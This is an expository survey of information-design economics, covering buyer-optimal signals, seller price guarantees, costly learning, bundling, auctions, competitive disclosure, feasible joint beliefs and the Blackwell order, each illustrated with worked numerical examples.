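The lower limit on profit depends on what information each side has. In *Privacy-Preserving Disclosure and Welfare* (2026), the region is also a triangle, but the lower limit on profit is the revenue from the best prices without any disclosure. For a single buyer who knows their own uniformly distributed value, that revenue is 0.25. *When Public Information Helps Consumers* (2026) proves that more public information, which both sides see, never lowers the seller's expected profit, because the seller can keep using the strategy that suited the coarser information.

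### A seller with a random price, or with data

A seller who doesn't know the buyer's signal can still secure p*. Suppose the value is uniform and the seller draws the price at random between 0.204 and 0.715, with density 0.796/p. A buyer with estimate m then pays, on average, at least

0.796 × (min(m, 0.715) − 0.204).

This function is concave in m, so its average over any feasible distribution of estimates is at least 0.204, its average over the values themselves. The seller's guarantee when moving first equals the seller's worst outcome when moving second.

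The buyer's position is less secure if the seller can supply information. If the seller could tell the buyer the exact value after the buyer had chosen the signal that is best for the buyer, profit would rise from 0.204 to 0.25. *Lemonade from Lemons* (2023) notes that Terstiege and Wasser qualified Roesler and Szentes's result in 2020 by allowing the seller to add information in this way. It also shows that the original bounds still hold when the seller has private information too, as long as the buyer is better informed. The bounds are also robust to one kind of disagreement. In *Disagreeing About What the Buyer Might Learn* (2026), the signal that holds the seller's expected profit to its minimum is still best for the buyer, and trade is still certain.

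In *Countering Price Discrimination with Buyer Information*, Strack and Yang (2024) let the seller hold data about the buyer, such as a browsing history. In their example, the buyer's value is uniform on [0, 1] and the seller can see whether it is above 1/2. A buyer who knows their value faces a price of 1/4 if it is below 1/2 and a price of 1/2 if it is above, and gains 0.156 on average.

The buyer does better with a signal that is statistically independent of the seller's data. One such signal reports the value's rank within its own half, so 0.1 and 0.6 produce the same message and the estimate 0.35. The estimates are then uniform between 1/4 and 3/4, and because the seller cannot use the data to infer which one the buyer has, the seller charges everyone the same price. Blurring this signal into a truncated Pareto distribution, by the same method as before, gives the seller about 0.274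 and the buyer about 0.225. Strack and Yang prove that a signal of this kind is always best for the buyer. Better data for the seller raise the seller's minimum profit and shrink the triangle.

### Learning that the seller cannot see

Roesler and Szentes assume that the seller knows which signal the buyer has. In *Learning Before Trading*, Ravid, Roesler and Szentes (2021) instead let the buyer privately choose a signal, at a cost that increases with its informativeness. The seller sets a price without seeing the choice. In equilibrium, the price and the signal are best responses to each other.

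When learning is free, a signal is a best response to the price p only if I_F(p) = I_G(p), because the difference between the two is the buyer's gain from learning the value in full. At the price 0.204, this difference is 0.204²/2, or about 0.021. A buyer who expected that price would secretly learn more, so the buyer's best outcome in the earlier model is not an equilibrium here.

At a price of 0.715, the buyer already knows from the truncated Pareto signal whether to buy, and would gain nothing by learning more. The seller is indifferent between 0.204 and 0.715, but at 0.204 the buyer would have a reason to learn more. The same signal therefore supports an equilibrium at a price of 0.715, in which the buyer's gain is only 0.04.

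Other equilibria exist when learning is free. In each of them the constraint binds at the price p, so the buyer buys exactly when the value is above p. With a uniform prior, the seller earns p(1 − p) and the buyer gains (1 − p)²/2. Equilibrium prices range from 0.5, where the buyer learns everything, to 0.715. Both sides do best at 0.5, where the seller earns 0.25 and the buyer gains 0.125.

Ravid and colleagues prove that when learning is costly and the cost shrinks toward zero, the equilibrium that remains is the worst one for both buyer and seller. The seller cannot charge a fixed price if the buyer pays to learn. Against a fixed price, the buyer would choose the cheapest useful signal, which has two messages, "buy" and "don't buy". The seller would then charge a price equal to one of the buyer's two resulting estimates of the good's value. At the lower price the buyer always buys, and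 at the higher one the buyer gains nothing, so the signal isn't worth its cost in either case.

The seller must therefore randomize over a range of prices, and all of these prices must earn the same profit. Equal profits make the distribution of estimates a truncated Pareto at every positive learning cost, and so also in the limit as the cost goes to zero. Among the equilibria with free learning, only the worst one has such a distribution.

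Ravid and colleagues work out a case in which the buyer's cost of information is a constant κ times the variance of the estimate. At κ = 1, estimates and prices range from about 0.23 to 0.73. The buyer's expected gain is about 0.07, the same as from learning nothing and accepting any price up to 0.5. As κ falls to 0.75, the signal becomes more informative and the seller's profit falls to its minimum of 0.204. Below 0.75, the buyer's signal stays the same and the seller charges 0.715 more and more often, about half the time at κ = 0.37. The buyer's gain tends to 0.04, so in this example cheaper information eventually leaves the buyer worse off.

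If the seller's production cost is at least as high as the buyer's average value, even a tiny learning cost eliminates trade, because the buyer chooses to learn nothing. For example, suppose the value is uniform between 0 and 1 and the production cost is 0.5. If the buyer already knew the value, the price would be 0.75, and the expected gains would be 0.031 for the buyer and 0.063 for the seller.

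These results assume a regular prior, meaning that v − (1 − F(v))/f(v) increases in v, where f is the density. Without regularity, the limit still minimizes the seller's profit, but it need not be the worst outcome for the buyer.

### Several goods

A seller of several goods can price each good, each combination, or lotteries over them. Finding the most profitable scheme is hard even with two goods and a fully informed buyer. Deb and Roesler (2023), in *Multi-Dimensional Screening*, show that the problem becomes simpler when the buyer's signal is chosen to be best for the buyer.

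Suppose the goods are interchangeable before any information arrives, meaning that swapping them leaves the joint distribution of values unchanged, and the buyer's value for a bundle is the sum of the values of the goods in it. Then one of the best signals reports only the total value of the goods. By symmetry, a buyer who expects the total to be t expects each of the n goods to be worth t/n. Because the estimates for different goods always move together, the seller gains nothing from separate prices and sells all the goods as one bundle. This reduces the problem to the one-good problem, with the total value as the state.

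If a buyer's values for two goods are independent and uniform on [0, 1], their sum has a triangular distribution on [0, 2]. The integral conditions then give a bundle price of 0.482, which the buyer always accepts. The buyer gains 0.518 on average, or 0.259 per good, compared with 0.296 when there is only one good.

Deb and Roesler prove that the buyer's gain per good never rises as the number of goods grows. It can rise when the buyer knows all the values. In the uniform case, the seller charges such a buyer 0.5 for each good when pricing them separately, and about 0.816 for the bundle when offering only the bundle. Bundling raises the buyer's gain per good from 0.125 to about 0.137 and also raises the seller's profit.

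Bundling also gives the seller the best guarantee against an unknown signal. In the uniform example, a random price for the bundle guarantees 0.482, while separate random prices guarantee at most twice 0.204, or about 0.408. This result depends on the goods being similar. If one value is uniform on [0, 1] and the other is uniform on [a, a + 1], separate prices give a better guarantee than any bundle price when a is large enough.

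### Several bidders

With one buyer, the signal that is best for the buyer is also the worst for the seller. *Information Design in Optimal Auctions* (Chen and Yang, 2020) shows that this need not hold with as few as two buyers. In its model, each bidder's value is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and each bidder gets a private signal that is independent of the others. Because values are either 0 or 1, any distribution of estimates with mean p is feasible. The seller knows how the signals are generated and runs the auction that maximizes revenue.

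In that auction, the seller ranks bidders by *virtual value*, which is a bidder's estimate minus an allowance for the discount the seller must give bidders with higher estimates. The bidder with the highest virtual value wins unless every virtual value is negative, and the seller's expected revenue is the average virtual value of the winner. For a truncated Pareto distribution that ends at 1, the virtual value is 1 at the top estimate and 0 at every lower estimate.

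When p = 1/2 and there is one bidder, the lowest estimate in the distribution is 0.187, and an estimate of 1 has probability 0.187. The seller earns 0.187 and the bidder 0.313. If two bidders each have this signal, the seller's revenue equals the probability that at least one has an estimate of 1, which is 1 − 0.813², or 0.339. This is still the lowest revenue that any pair of signals allows.

But it is no longer the best outcome for the bidders. With one buyer and certain trade, the total gain was fixed at the mean, so the buyer could gain only if the seller's profit fell. With two bidders, the total gain grows as the estimates spread out, provided the good goes to the bidder with the higher estimate. Chen and Yang find that the best signal for these two bidders gives each an estimate of 0 with a small positive probability. The seller keeps the good if both estimates are 0. The wider spread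 raises the total gain by more than it raises the seller's revenue.

The more bidders there are, the more information can hurt them as a group. If ten bidders each had the one-bidder signal, the seller would earn 1 − 0.813¹⁰, or about 0.87, compared with 0.5 if all ten were uninformed. Chen and Yang show that as the number of bidders grows, the best signal for the bidders and the worst for the seller both approach no disclosure. In the example with p = 1/2, the bidders' joint gain rises from one bidder to two, then falls as more bidders are added.

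These results require every bidder to have the same signal. This requirement does not affect the seller's lowest possible revenue, but bidders can sometimes gain more in total when their signals differ, and that gain may not shrink to zero as the number of bidders grows.

### A seller who designs the information and the menu

Online sellers often know more than a buyer does about how well a product suits that buyer, and they use recommendations to influence what buyers learn. Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2025), in *Screening with Persuasion*, study a seller who chooses both the signal buyers receive about their values and a public menu of qualities and prices. A buyer with value v who buys quality q at price p gains vq − p. The most profitable menu for the seller often has a continuum of qualities if buyers know their values and these vary continuously, but it always has finitely many when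 the seller also controls the signal.

The proof compares two effects of pooling a small group of buyers with neighboring values. Suppose that buyers' values and the qualities of the seller's goods are both uniform on [0, 1], and that better goods go to buyers with higher values. Consider the buyers with values between 0.6 and 0.7.

First, the seller gives every buyer with a value between 0.60 and 0.70 the group's average quality, 0.65, while they still know their own values. The seller loses about 0.00017, which is 0.1³/6. Then the seller also stops telling these buyers their exact values, so each has the estimate 0.65. The increase in quality from 0.60 to 0.65 used to sell at 0.60 per unit of quality, the lowest value in the group, and now sells at 0.65. Every buyer with a value of at least 0.60, 40% of the total, therefore pays 0.05 × 0.05 more. The seller gains 0.001 from this second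 step, six times the loss from the first.

Pooling a group of buyers causes a loss only on the buyers in the group, and this loss shrinks with the cube of the group's width. The gain comes from buyers above the group as well and shrinks only with the square of the width. The gain is therefore larger when the group is narrow enough, so no best menu separates all the buyers in an interval.

This does not rule out a menu with infinitely many separate items whose qualities crowd together at some point. Bergemann and colleagues prove that qualities cannot crowd together at the top, because each step up in quality must be larger than the one before, and infinitely many growing steps would exceed the highest possible quality. They use the pooling argument to rule out crowding at the bottom. If the seller has a fixed stock, the growing steps also limit the number of items to fewer than the ratio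 of the highest quality to the lowest, so qualities between 1 and 3 allow at most two items.

With only five possible values, evenly spaced and equally likely, the seller can gain by pooling the lowest two. Bergemann and colleagues prove that, for evenly spaced values with any probabilities, some pooling is optimal whenever the distribution's entropy, a measure of its unpredictability, exceeds that of nine equally likely values.

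### When the seller can throw goods away

The seller's two choices face slightly different constraints. The distribution of estimates must be a mean-preserving contraction of the distribution of values. The distribution of qualities sold must come from the stock. The seller can pool goods by offering lotteries over them, which also produces a mean-preserving contraction, or leave goods unsold, which lowers the average quality sold below the average in stock.

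Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2026), in *Information Design and Mechanism Design*, write both constraints with quantile functions. Let V(t) and Q(t) be the value and the quality at rank t, W(t) the buyers' estimates and X(t) the qualities sold. For every x between 0 and 1,

∫ₓ¹ W(t) dt ≤ ∫ₓ¹ V(t) dt and ∫ₓ¹ X(t) dt ≤ ∫ₓ¹ Q(t) dt.

For the estimates, the two sides must be equal at x = 0, which is ordinary majorization. The qualities need only satisfy *weak majorization*, which drops this equality and covers any distribution the seller can reach by pooling goods and then lowering some of their qualities, possibly to zero.

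The uniform example shows why average quality sold should not be required to equal average quality in stock. Suppose the seller tells buyers only whether their value is in the top two-thirds, and sells each buyer in that group a random item from the best two-thirds of the stock. These buyers' estimated value and the average quality they receive are both 2/3, so each pays 4/9 and revenue is 8/27, or 0.296. The best menu for buyers who know their values earns only 0.208. Because the seller withholds the worst third of the stock, the average quality sold, counting zeros for buyers who get nothing, is 4/9, against 1/2 in stock. Requiring equal means would wrongly exclude this plan. Buyers' estimates still average 1/2, because the bottom third count in that average, with an estimate of 1/6, even though they get nothing.

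In this notation the revenue is

X(0)W(0) + ∫ (1 − t) W(t) dX(t),

which is linear in W when X is fixed and linear in X when W is fixed. Some best plan therefore uses an extreme point of each constraint set. For quantile functions that satisfy the majorization constraint, Kleiner and colleagues showed that the extreme points either reveal everything in an interval or pool it into a single estimate. The pairs of estimates that a sender may need in ordinary persuasion don't arise.

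If the seller controls only the information and must sell the whole stock, with better goods going to buyers with higher estimates, whether pooling raises profit depends on the distribution of qualities. If the goods are identical, the seller does best by disclosing nothing and charging a price based on the average value. For some distributions with a long upper tail, full disclosure is best.

The same mathematics applies to an auction of one good among N bidders, because a bidder at rank t wins with probability t^(N−1) when the highest value wins. In a second-price auction without a reserve price, the winner pays the second-highest bid, so the seller benefits from close competition between the top bidders. With five bidders, the seller does best by letting those in the bottom 60% of the distribution learn their values and telling the rest only that they are in the top 40%. On average, two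 of the five are in this top group. As bidders are added, the group covers a smaller share of the distribution but still contains about two bidders on average.

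## What changes when several people send or receive information?

A sender who competes for a receiver's favor must consider what the other senders reveal. The integral test still applies to each sender's distribution of estimates separately, so competition affects only which feasible distribution a sender prefers. Adding receivers changes what is feasible, because a joint distribution of beliefs can be impossible to produce with any signal even when each receiver's own distribution passes the test.

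### Two schools and one prize

In *Grade Inflation and Education Quality*, Boleslavsky and Cotton (2012) study two schools that each have one graduate competing for the same prize, such as a job. Each graduate independently has high ability with probability m. An evaluator gives the prize to the graduate who seems more likely to have high ability, and tosses a coin if they seem equally likely. Each school commits to a grading policy and wants its graduate to win. Because ability is either high or low, a school can produce any distribution on [0,1] with mean m for the evaluator's estimate of the probability that its graduate has high ability.

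Suppose m = 0.3. If both schools reveal ability exactly, each wins half the time. But if one school switches to meaningless grades, its estimate is always 0.3, and it wins whenever the other school's graduate has low ability, which is 70% of the time. If both schools use meaningless grades, each again wins half the time, but one of them could switch to grades that produce an estimate of 0.31 with probability 0.3/0.31 and 0 otherwise, and win about 97% of the time. Neither situation is an equilibrium, because in each a school can gain by changing its policy alone.

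In equilibrium, both schools produce estimates that are uniform on [0, 2m], which is [0, 0.6] here. Against a rival that does this, an estimate x wins with probability x/(2m) up to 2m and with certainty above that. This probability is a concave function of x, so by Jensen's inequality, no distribution with mean m wins more often than an estimate that always equals m, which wins half the time. The uniform distribution also wins half the time, because all its estimates are on the straight part of the function. So neither school can gain by switching. Full disclosure wins only 30% of the time, because an estimate of 1 wins no more often than an estimate of 0.6.

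If m is above 1/2, the interval [0, 2m] extends past 1, so each school instead produces the estimate 1 with probability 2 − 1/m and otherwise an estimate uniform on [0, 2(1 − m)]. For m = 0.75, the estimate is 1 two-thirds of the time and otherwise uniform on [0, 0.5]. An estimate x wins with probability 2x/3 up to 0.5, 1/3 from there to just below 1, and 2/3 at 1, where ties are common. These probabilities never exceed 2x/3, which averages 1/2 for every distribution with mean 0.75, so no such distribution wins more than half the time.

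When the schools differ, the weaker one copies the stronger one's distribution of estimates as often as it can. If their graduates have high ability with probabilities 0.4 and 0.3, the stronger school's estimates are uniform on [0, 0.8]. A quarter of the time, the weaker school reveals that its graduate has low ability, and otherwise its estimates follow the same uniform distribution. It wins 37.5% of the time. *Competition in Information Disclosure* reports more generally that, with two senders and a yes-or-no state, a sender who faces a stronger opponent discloses more, in the sense of second-order stochastic dominance.

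If graduates' abilities are fixed, vague grades make the evaluator's choices worse. When both schools have quality m = 1/2, the evaluator picks a high-ability graduate 67% of the time, compared with 75% if grades reveal ability. But Boleslavsky and Cotton let schools invest in quality. If quality m costs a school m², both schools choose m = 1/2 when they control their grades. They choose only 1/4 when grades reveal ability, and the evaluator then picks a high-ability graduate just 44% of the time. When grades reveal ability, an extra 0.01 of quality raises a school's chance of winning by 0.005. When two schools of equal quality m control their grades, it raises that chance by 0.005/m, because a better school can also make its whole range of grades more convincing.

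### More senders, more disclosure

Hulko and Whitmeyer (2017), in *A Game of Random Variables*, solve the game for n senders. If m is at most 1/n, each sender's distribution function is (x/(nm))^(1/(n−1)) on [0, nm]. The highest of the n − 1 rival estimates is then uniform on [0, nm], so a sender's chance of winning again rises linearly with its estimate and then stays flat. If m is above 1/n, each sender also produces the estimate 1 with positive probability. For m = 0.3, this probability is zero with three senders, 12% with four and 29% with ten, compared with 30% under full disclosure.

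Au and Kawai (2020), in *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders*, prove that there is a unique symmetric equilibrium when the senders start out equal. In this equilibrium, each sender discloses more aggressively as the number of senders grows, and approaches full disclosure as that number goes to infinity.

Hulko and Whitmeyer point out that their solution may not be feasible under other priors. For example, if every product is certain to have quality 1/2, no signal can spread the estimates. When the solution is not feasible, the integral conditions limit what each sender can do, and they can make full disclosure an equilibrium with only a few senders.

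Suppose each of n senders has a state with continuous distribution function F, and all but one disclose everything. The remaining sender wins with probability F(x)^(n−1) when the estimate of its state is x. If this function is convex, that sender wants the most spread-out feasible distribution, which is the prior, so full disclosure is an equilibrium. Hwang, Kim and Boleslavsky (2022), in *Competitive Advertising and Pricing*, prove that convexity is also necessary. If F^(n−1) bends downward somewhere, a sender gains by pooling states there.

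Under a uniform prior, full disclosure is an equilibrium with just two senders, because F(x) = x is convex. If instead F(x) = √x, which has mean 1/3, two senders do not fully disclose. Both produce estimates that are uniform on [0, 2/3], as they would for a yes-or-no state with the same mean. With three senders, F² is the straight line x, so full disclosure is an equilibrium.

For every prior whose density f is positive throughout the range and has a bounded slope, F^(n−1) becomes convex once there are enough senders. Its second derivative has the same sign as (n − 2)f² + F × f′, and only the first term grows with n. With many rivals, a middling estimate almost never wins, so a sender loses little by turning some middling estimates into poor ones to get a few excellent ones.

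When full disclosure is not an equilibrium, Hwang and colleagues show that the unique symmetric equilibrium G has two properties. The function G^(n−1) is convex, and near almost every estimate either G equals F or G^(n−1) is a straight line. A sender therefore never wants to pool more, and wants to reveal more only where everything is already public. Their example has values between 0 and 3 with a density proportional to e^(−v):

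| Number of firms | Values that each firm reveals exactly |
|---|---|
| 2 | None |
| 3 | Below 0.36 |
| 7 | Below 1.50 |
| 14 | Below 2.43 |
| 21 | Below 2.99 |
| 22 or more | All |

The firms blur the values above the cutoff, as in upper censorship, but they spread the estimates over an interval instead of using a single one, which a rival could easily beat by a small margin.

Hwang and colleagues also let firms set prices. Suppose two firms face a buyer whose value for each product has distribution function x^0.9. The price is 0.474 when the firms choose what to reveal, compared with 0.494 when the buyer knows both values. The buyer sometimes picks the worse product but gains 0.158 on average, compared with 0.149 under full information. If the exponent is 0.75 instead, letting firms choose what to reveal still lowers the price, but it also lowers the buyer's average gain, from 0.156 to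 0.143. A rule that forces firms to reveal everything can therefore help or hurt buyers.

The result is also weaker when the buyer can choose not to buy. A firm then gains by pooling values around the price so that the buyer is just willing to buy, and full disclosure is never an equilibrium if that option matters. The equilibrium still approaches full disclosure as the number of firms grows.

These results assume independent states and, mostly, equal senders. *Competitive Information Design with Asymmetric Senders* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2024) shows that an equilibrium may not exist when senders differ. If the states are correlated, good news about one proposal is also good news about its rival, which makes disclosure less attractive. *Competitive Disclosure of Correlated Information* (Au and Kawai) calls this the good-news curse. It also describes an opposing effect, the underdog handicap,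 which dominates when the two proposals differ in expected quality and are highly correlated. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) shows that when several senders inform the receiver about one common state, competition has no general tendency to increase disclosure.

### Beliefs that cannot occur together

Suppose two people share the prior that a yes-or-no state is "yes" with probability 1/2. After a signal, each person's probability of "yes" is either 1/4 or 3/4, equally often. Each person's distribution of beliefs is feasible alone, since it averages to the prior. But one person's belief can't be 3/4 exactly when the other's is 1/4, because the state would then have to be "yes" on three-quarters of those occasions and also on one-quarter of them.

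Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2020), in *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs*, ask which joint distributions of beliefs some signal can produce. Two people can both learn about the same state and still have independent beliefs, meaning that neither person's belief contains information about the other's.

Suppose two people each have a belief of 1/4 or 3/4 that the state is "yes", and the four combinations of low and high beliefs are equally likely. Let the state be "yes" if both beliefs are high, "no" if both are low, and the result of a coin toss otherwise. When one person's belief is high, the state is certain to be "yes" half the time and depends on the coin the other half, so the probability of "yes" is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, as required. To produce these beliefs by sending signals about an existing state, the sender gives both people "high" half the time when the state is "yes". The other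 half of the time, a coin toss decides which person gets "high" and which gets "low". When the state is "no", the sender does the same with "high" and "low" reversed.

No signal can give two people independent beliefs that are each equally likely to be 0.22 or 0.78. Let q(HL) be the probability of "yes" when the first person's belief is high and the second's is low, and so on. When the second person's belief is high, the first person's is equally likely to be high or low, so q(HH) and q(LH) must average 0.78, which gives q(HH) + q(LH) = 1.56. Similarly, when the first person's belief is low, q(LH) and q(LL) must average 0.22, so q(LH) + q(LL) = 0.44. Subtracting gives q(HH) − q(LL) = 1.12, but two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. For example, if q(LH) were 0.5, q(HH) would have to be 1.06 and q(LL) would have to be −0.06.

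Arieli and colleagues consider two people whose beliefs about a yes-or-no state are independent and have the same distribution, symmetric around 1/2, when both answers are equally likely beforehand. They show that these beliefs are feasible exactly when the uniform distribution on [0,1] is a mean-preserving spread of that shared distribution. This is why the limit on d is the same as for a single receiver with a uniform prior on [0,1] and estimates of 1/2 ± d.

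Such beliefs are possible when each person sees only their own number, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the state is "yes" if the two numbers add up to more than 1. A person whose number is s then believes "yes" has probability s, so both beliefs are uniform and independent. Giving each person less precise information about their own number, separately, can produce any mean-preserving contraction of the uniform distribution while keeping the beliefs independent. Telling each person only whether their number is above 1/2 gives the example with 1/4 and 3/4.

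### The general condition

The other direction of the proof uses a condition that applies to all pairs of beliefs, independent or not. Let x₁ and x₂ be the two people's beliefs, and let A and B be any two sets of beliefs. If the state is "yes" and x₁ is in A, then either x₂ is in B or it is not. Therefore

P(yes, x₁ in A) ≤ P(yes, x₂ in B) + P(x₁ in A, x₂ not in B).

The probability P(yes, x₁ in A) is the contribution of the beliefs in A to the first person's average belief, so the joint distribution of beliefs is enough to calculate every term. Arieli and colleagues credit Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera (1995) with proving that a joint distribution is feasible if this inequality holds for all A and B, both as written and with the two people swapped.

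The condition can be read as a quantitative form of Aumann's agreement theorem. By that theorem, people who share a prior cannot hold different beliefs if those beliefs are common knowledge. In the inequality, if x₁ is in A exactly when x₂ is in B, the last term is zero, and the two people's average beliefs on that event must be equal. If the two events only roughly coincide, the averages can differ only slightly.

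For independent symmetric beliefs, let A be the top share t of the first person's beliefs and B the bottom share t of the second's. If the top share contributes T to the average belief, the bottom share contributes t − T by symmetry, and the last term is t(1 − t). The inequality then becomes T ≤ t − t²/2, which is the quantile test against the uniform distribution, because the top share t of a uniform distribution contributes t − t²/2.

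With A = {0.78} and B = {0.22}, the condition also gives the lowest rate at which the two people can hold the same belief, which is 56%. Independent beliefs would match only 50% of the time, so they narrowly fail the condition. Beliefs close enough to 1/2 can be negatively correlated. For example, if each person's belief is either 1/3 or 2/3, the two people can disagree two-thirds of the time.

The uniform test requires the distribution of beliefs to be symmetric around 1/2. Suppose each person independently learns with probability 0.293 that the state is "yes", and the state is "yes" whenever at least one of them learns this. Neither learns it with probability 0.707², which is 1/2, so the prior probability of "yes" is 1/2. A person who hears nothing assigns "yes" a probability of 0.293, the chance that the other person heard. The two people's beliefs are independent and feasible, but they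 fail the test because the integral of each belief's cumulative distribution function up to 1/2 is 0.146, above the uniform distribution's 0.125.

With three or more people, checking every pair is not enough to show that their joint beliefs are feasible. Arieli and colleagues describe a mediator who trades a good worth 1 if the state is "yes" and 0 otherwise. Each person trades at a price equal to their own belief that the state is "yes" and so expects to break even, which means the mediator also breaks even on average. Joint beliefs are feasible exactly when no trading plan would guarantee the mediator an average profit even if every unit the mediator had to supply turned out to be worth 1.

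Suppose three people's beliefs are independent and uniform, so that every pair passes. The mediator sells a unit to each person with a belief above 2/3 and buys one from each person with a belief below 1/3. On average, the sales bring in 2/3 more than the purchases cost. The mediator has to supply 5/9 of a unit on average, worth at most 5/9, so the average profit is at least 1/9. Therefore, no signal can produce these beliefs.

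Three people can hold independent beliefs of 1/4 or 3/4 if each receives an independent message, equally likely to be high or low, and the state is whichever most of the messages indicate. A high message is then correct unless both others are low, which happens a quarter of the time. Four people can't hold such beliefs. Each message would have to match the state three-quarters of the time, so three of the four would match on average. But at most 2.75 can match on average, because that is the average size of the larger group when four independent messages split between high and low. Arieli and colleagues prove that any distribution of beliefs becomes infeasible for enough independent people, unless the belief always takes the same value.

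### Driving two people apart

Suppose a sender wants two receivers to disagree, and the sender's payoff is the squared difference between their beliefs. Arieli and colleagues show that the highest average payoff is p(1 − p), where p is the prior probability that the state is "yes". The sender can achieve this by telling one receiver the state and the other nothing.

If a state is either 0 or 1 and has prior probability p of being 1, the average squared difference between two people's beliefs about it is at most p(1 − p). In the proof, the distance between two random quantities is the square root of their average squared difference. A person's error, the state minus their belief, is uncorrelated with the belief, so the lines from the belief to the prior and to the state meet at a right angle. Every feasible belief therefore lies on a sphere whose diameter runs from the prior to the state.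 Two points on a sphere are never farther apart than the ends of a diameter, and the squared length of this diameter is p(1 − p).

A sender who cares more about large disagreements may do better by misleading one person at a time. Suppose there are two people, the payoff is the cube of the difference between their beliefs, and p = 1/2. Telling one person everything and the other nothing gives an expected payoff of 0.125. Now suppose that when the state is "no", the sender tells one person, chosen by a coin flip, and sends the other a blank message. When the state is "yes", both get the blank message. Anyone who gets a blank message then believes the state is "yes" with probability 2/3. The two beliefs are 0 and 2/3 half the time and equal otherwise, so the expected payoff is 0.148.

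The same geometry limits how far two people's beliefs can move in opposite directions. When p = 1/2, the covariance between their beliefs cannot be below −1/32. In the extreme case, one person's belief is 1/4 or 3/4. The other person usually learns nothing, but sometimes learns for certain that the first person's message was misleading.

With one receiver and a yes-or-no state, an extreme point of the set of feasible belief distributions has at most two beliefs. Arieli and colleagues construct an extreme point for two receivers that has infinitely many pairs of beliefs, so a sender can no longer limit the search to a few messages.

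### Signals that reveal nothing about each other

*Private Private Information* (He, Sandomirskiy and Tamuz, 2021) extends the result on independent beliefs to two people whose distributions differ and need not be symmetric. The test uses the *conjugate* of the first person's distribution, which is found by drawing the distribution function in the unit square and reflecting it across the diagonal from top left to bottom right. Each single belief with positive probability becomes a gap whose length equals that probability, and each gap becomes a single belief. For a yes-or-no state, two independent beliefs are feasible exactly when the second person's distribution is a mean-preserving contraction of this conjugate.

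The uniform distribution is its own conjugate. Beliefs of 1/4 or 3/4 divide the interval from 0 to 1 into lengths of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so their conjugate puts these probabilities on 0, 1/2 and 1. This conjugate is the three-state prior from earlier, and estimates of 1/4 and 3/4 pass the test against it. These estimates are a strict contraction of the conjugate, so the second person could learn more while the two people's information stays independent. The second person could learn the state half the time and nothing otherwise, while the first still has beliefs of 1/4 or 3/4.

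He and colleagues apply this to a recommender who knows whether a job applicant is qualified and must not reveal a sensitive attribute, such as age group. Suppose that half the applicants are in group A, where 75% are qualified, and half are in group B, where 25% are. The best recommendation has three messages:

| | "Qualified" | "Not qualified" | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 25%, all of them qualified | 25%, none qualified | 50%, all of them qualified |
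| Group B | 25%, all of them qualified | 25%, none qualified | 50%, none qualified |

Each message is equally common in both groups, so it reveals nothing about which group an applicant belongs to. This property is a fairness criterion known as *statistical parity*. The employer learns the truth about half the applicants. Kevin He and colleagues prove that, for a yes-or-no state, this recommendation is at least as useful to every employer as any other that is independent of the group. With three or more states, there may be several best recommendations, and the choice among them depends on the employer's decision.

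The protection depends on the employer not knowing the applicant's group. An employer who learned the group from another source could tell that blank messages in group A all belong to qualified applicants and all those in group B to unqualified ones.

Independence also limits how much information people can have in total. For a yes-or-no state, He and colleagues show that the variances of all the people's beliefs add up to at most p(1 − p), which is 1/4 for an even prior. Like the variance check for one receiver, this condition is necessary but not sufficient. Three independent uniform beliefs have variances of 1/12 each and so reach the limit, but the mediator's profit shows that they are impossible. Reaching the limit would require the state, which is 0 or 1, to equal the sum of the three beliefs minus 1, which is almost never a whole number.

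Dividing information between people can still produce gains under this limit. Suppose two clients each guess which of two equally likely states is true, earning 1 for a correct guess and losing 1 for a wrong one. If a consultant tells one client everything and the other nothing, they earn 1 in total on average. If each client's belief is instead either 0.293 or 1, independently of the other's, they earn 1.17 in total on average. He and colleagues show that no pair of independent signals gives a higher total.

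## When is the posterior mean not enough?

Two signals with the same distribution of posterior means are equally useful to a buyer or a forecaster, but not to everyone. Suppose the state is 0, 1/2 or 1 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and a signal reports only whether the state is 1/2. The posterior mean is 1/2 after either message, the same as with no signal. But a person who bets on whether the state is 1/2 wins every time with this signal and only half the time without it.

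### Ranking signals for every decision

One signal ranks above another in the *Blackwell order* if every decision maker does at least as well with the first as with the second, whatever their prior and payoffs. Blackwell showed that this happens exactly when the second signal is a garbling of the first, meaning that it can be produced by adding randomness to the first signal's messages.

A better signal in this sense always has more spread-out posterior means. If the worse signal comes from scrambling the better signal's messages, the posterior mean after each scrambled message is an average of the posterior means after the original messages. The better signal's posterior mean therefore equals the worse signal's plus noise with mean zero.

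The converse fails, because a signal can have more spread-out posterior means without being more informative. Under the three-state prior, the "low" or "high" signal gives estimates of 1/4 and 3/4, which are more spread out than those from the report on whether the state is 1/2. The "low" or "high" signal helps a buyer facing a price of 1/2, who gains nothing from the report. But after either "low" or "high", the state is still as likely to be 1/2 as not, so the person betting on whether the state is 1/2 learns nothing useful. Since the report does help that person, neither signal ranks above the other.

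Ranking signals for every decision requires comparing whole posterior beliefs, where a belief is a list of probabilities, one for each state. By *Blackwell's theorem*, one signal ranks above another exactly when its distribution of posterior beliefs is a mean-preserving spread of the other's. This means that adding noise to the less informative belief produces the more informative signal's distribution, and that the noise averages zero in every entry of the list, at every value of the less informative belief.

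Liang gives an example with two equally likely states. A message names the true state with probability 3/4 and the other state with probability 1/4. One signal sends a single message of this kind, and another sends two that are independent given the state. The probability of the first state then has these distributions:

| Signal | Possible beliefs | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| One message | 1/4, 3/4 | 1/2, 1/2 |
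| Two messages | 1/10, 1/2, 9/10 | 5/16, 3/8, 5/16 |

Adding noise to the beliefs in the first row gives those in the second. A belief of 3/4 moves to 9/10 with probability 5/8 and to 1/2 with probability 3/8, which averages 3/4. Similarly, a belief of 1/4 moves to 1/10 with probability 5/8 and to 1/2 with probability 3/8, which averages 1/4. Ignoring the second message turns the better signal back into the worse one.

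The better signal may not improve a particular decision. A person who guesses the state is right 75% of the time with either signal, because a second message either confirms the guess or makes the two states equally likely. By contrast, someone who can buy an asset for 0.8 that is worth 1 in the first state and 0 in the second never buys after one message, but does buy after two messages that both point to the first state. The average gain from having the second message is 0.1 × 5/16, or about 0.03.

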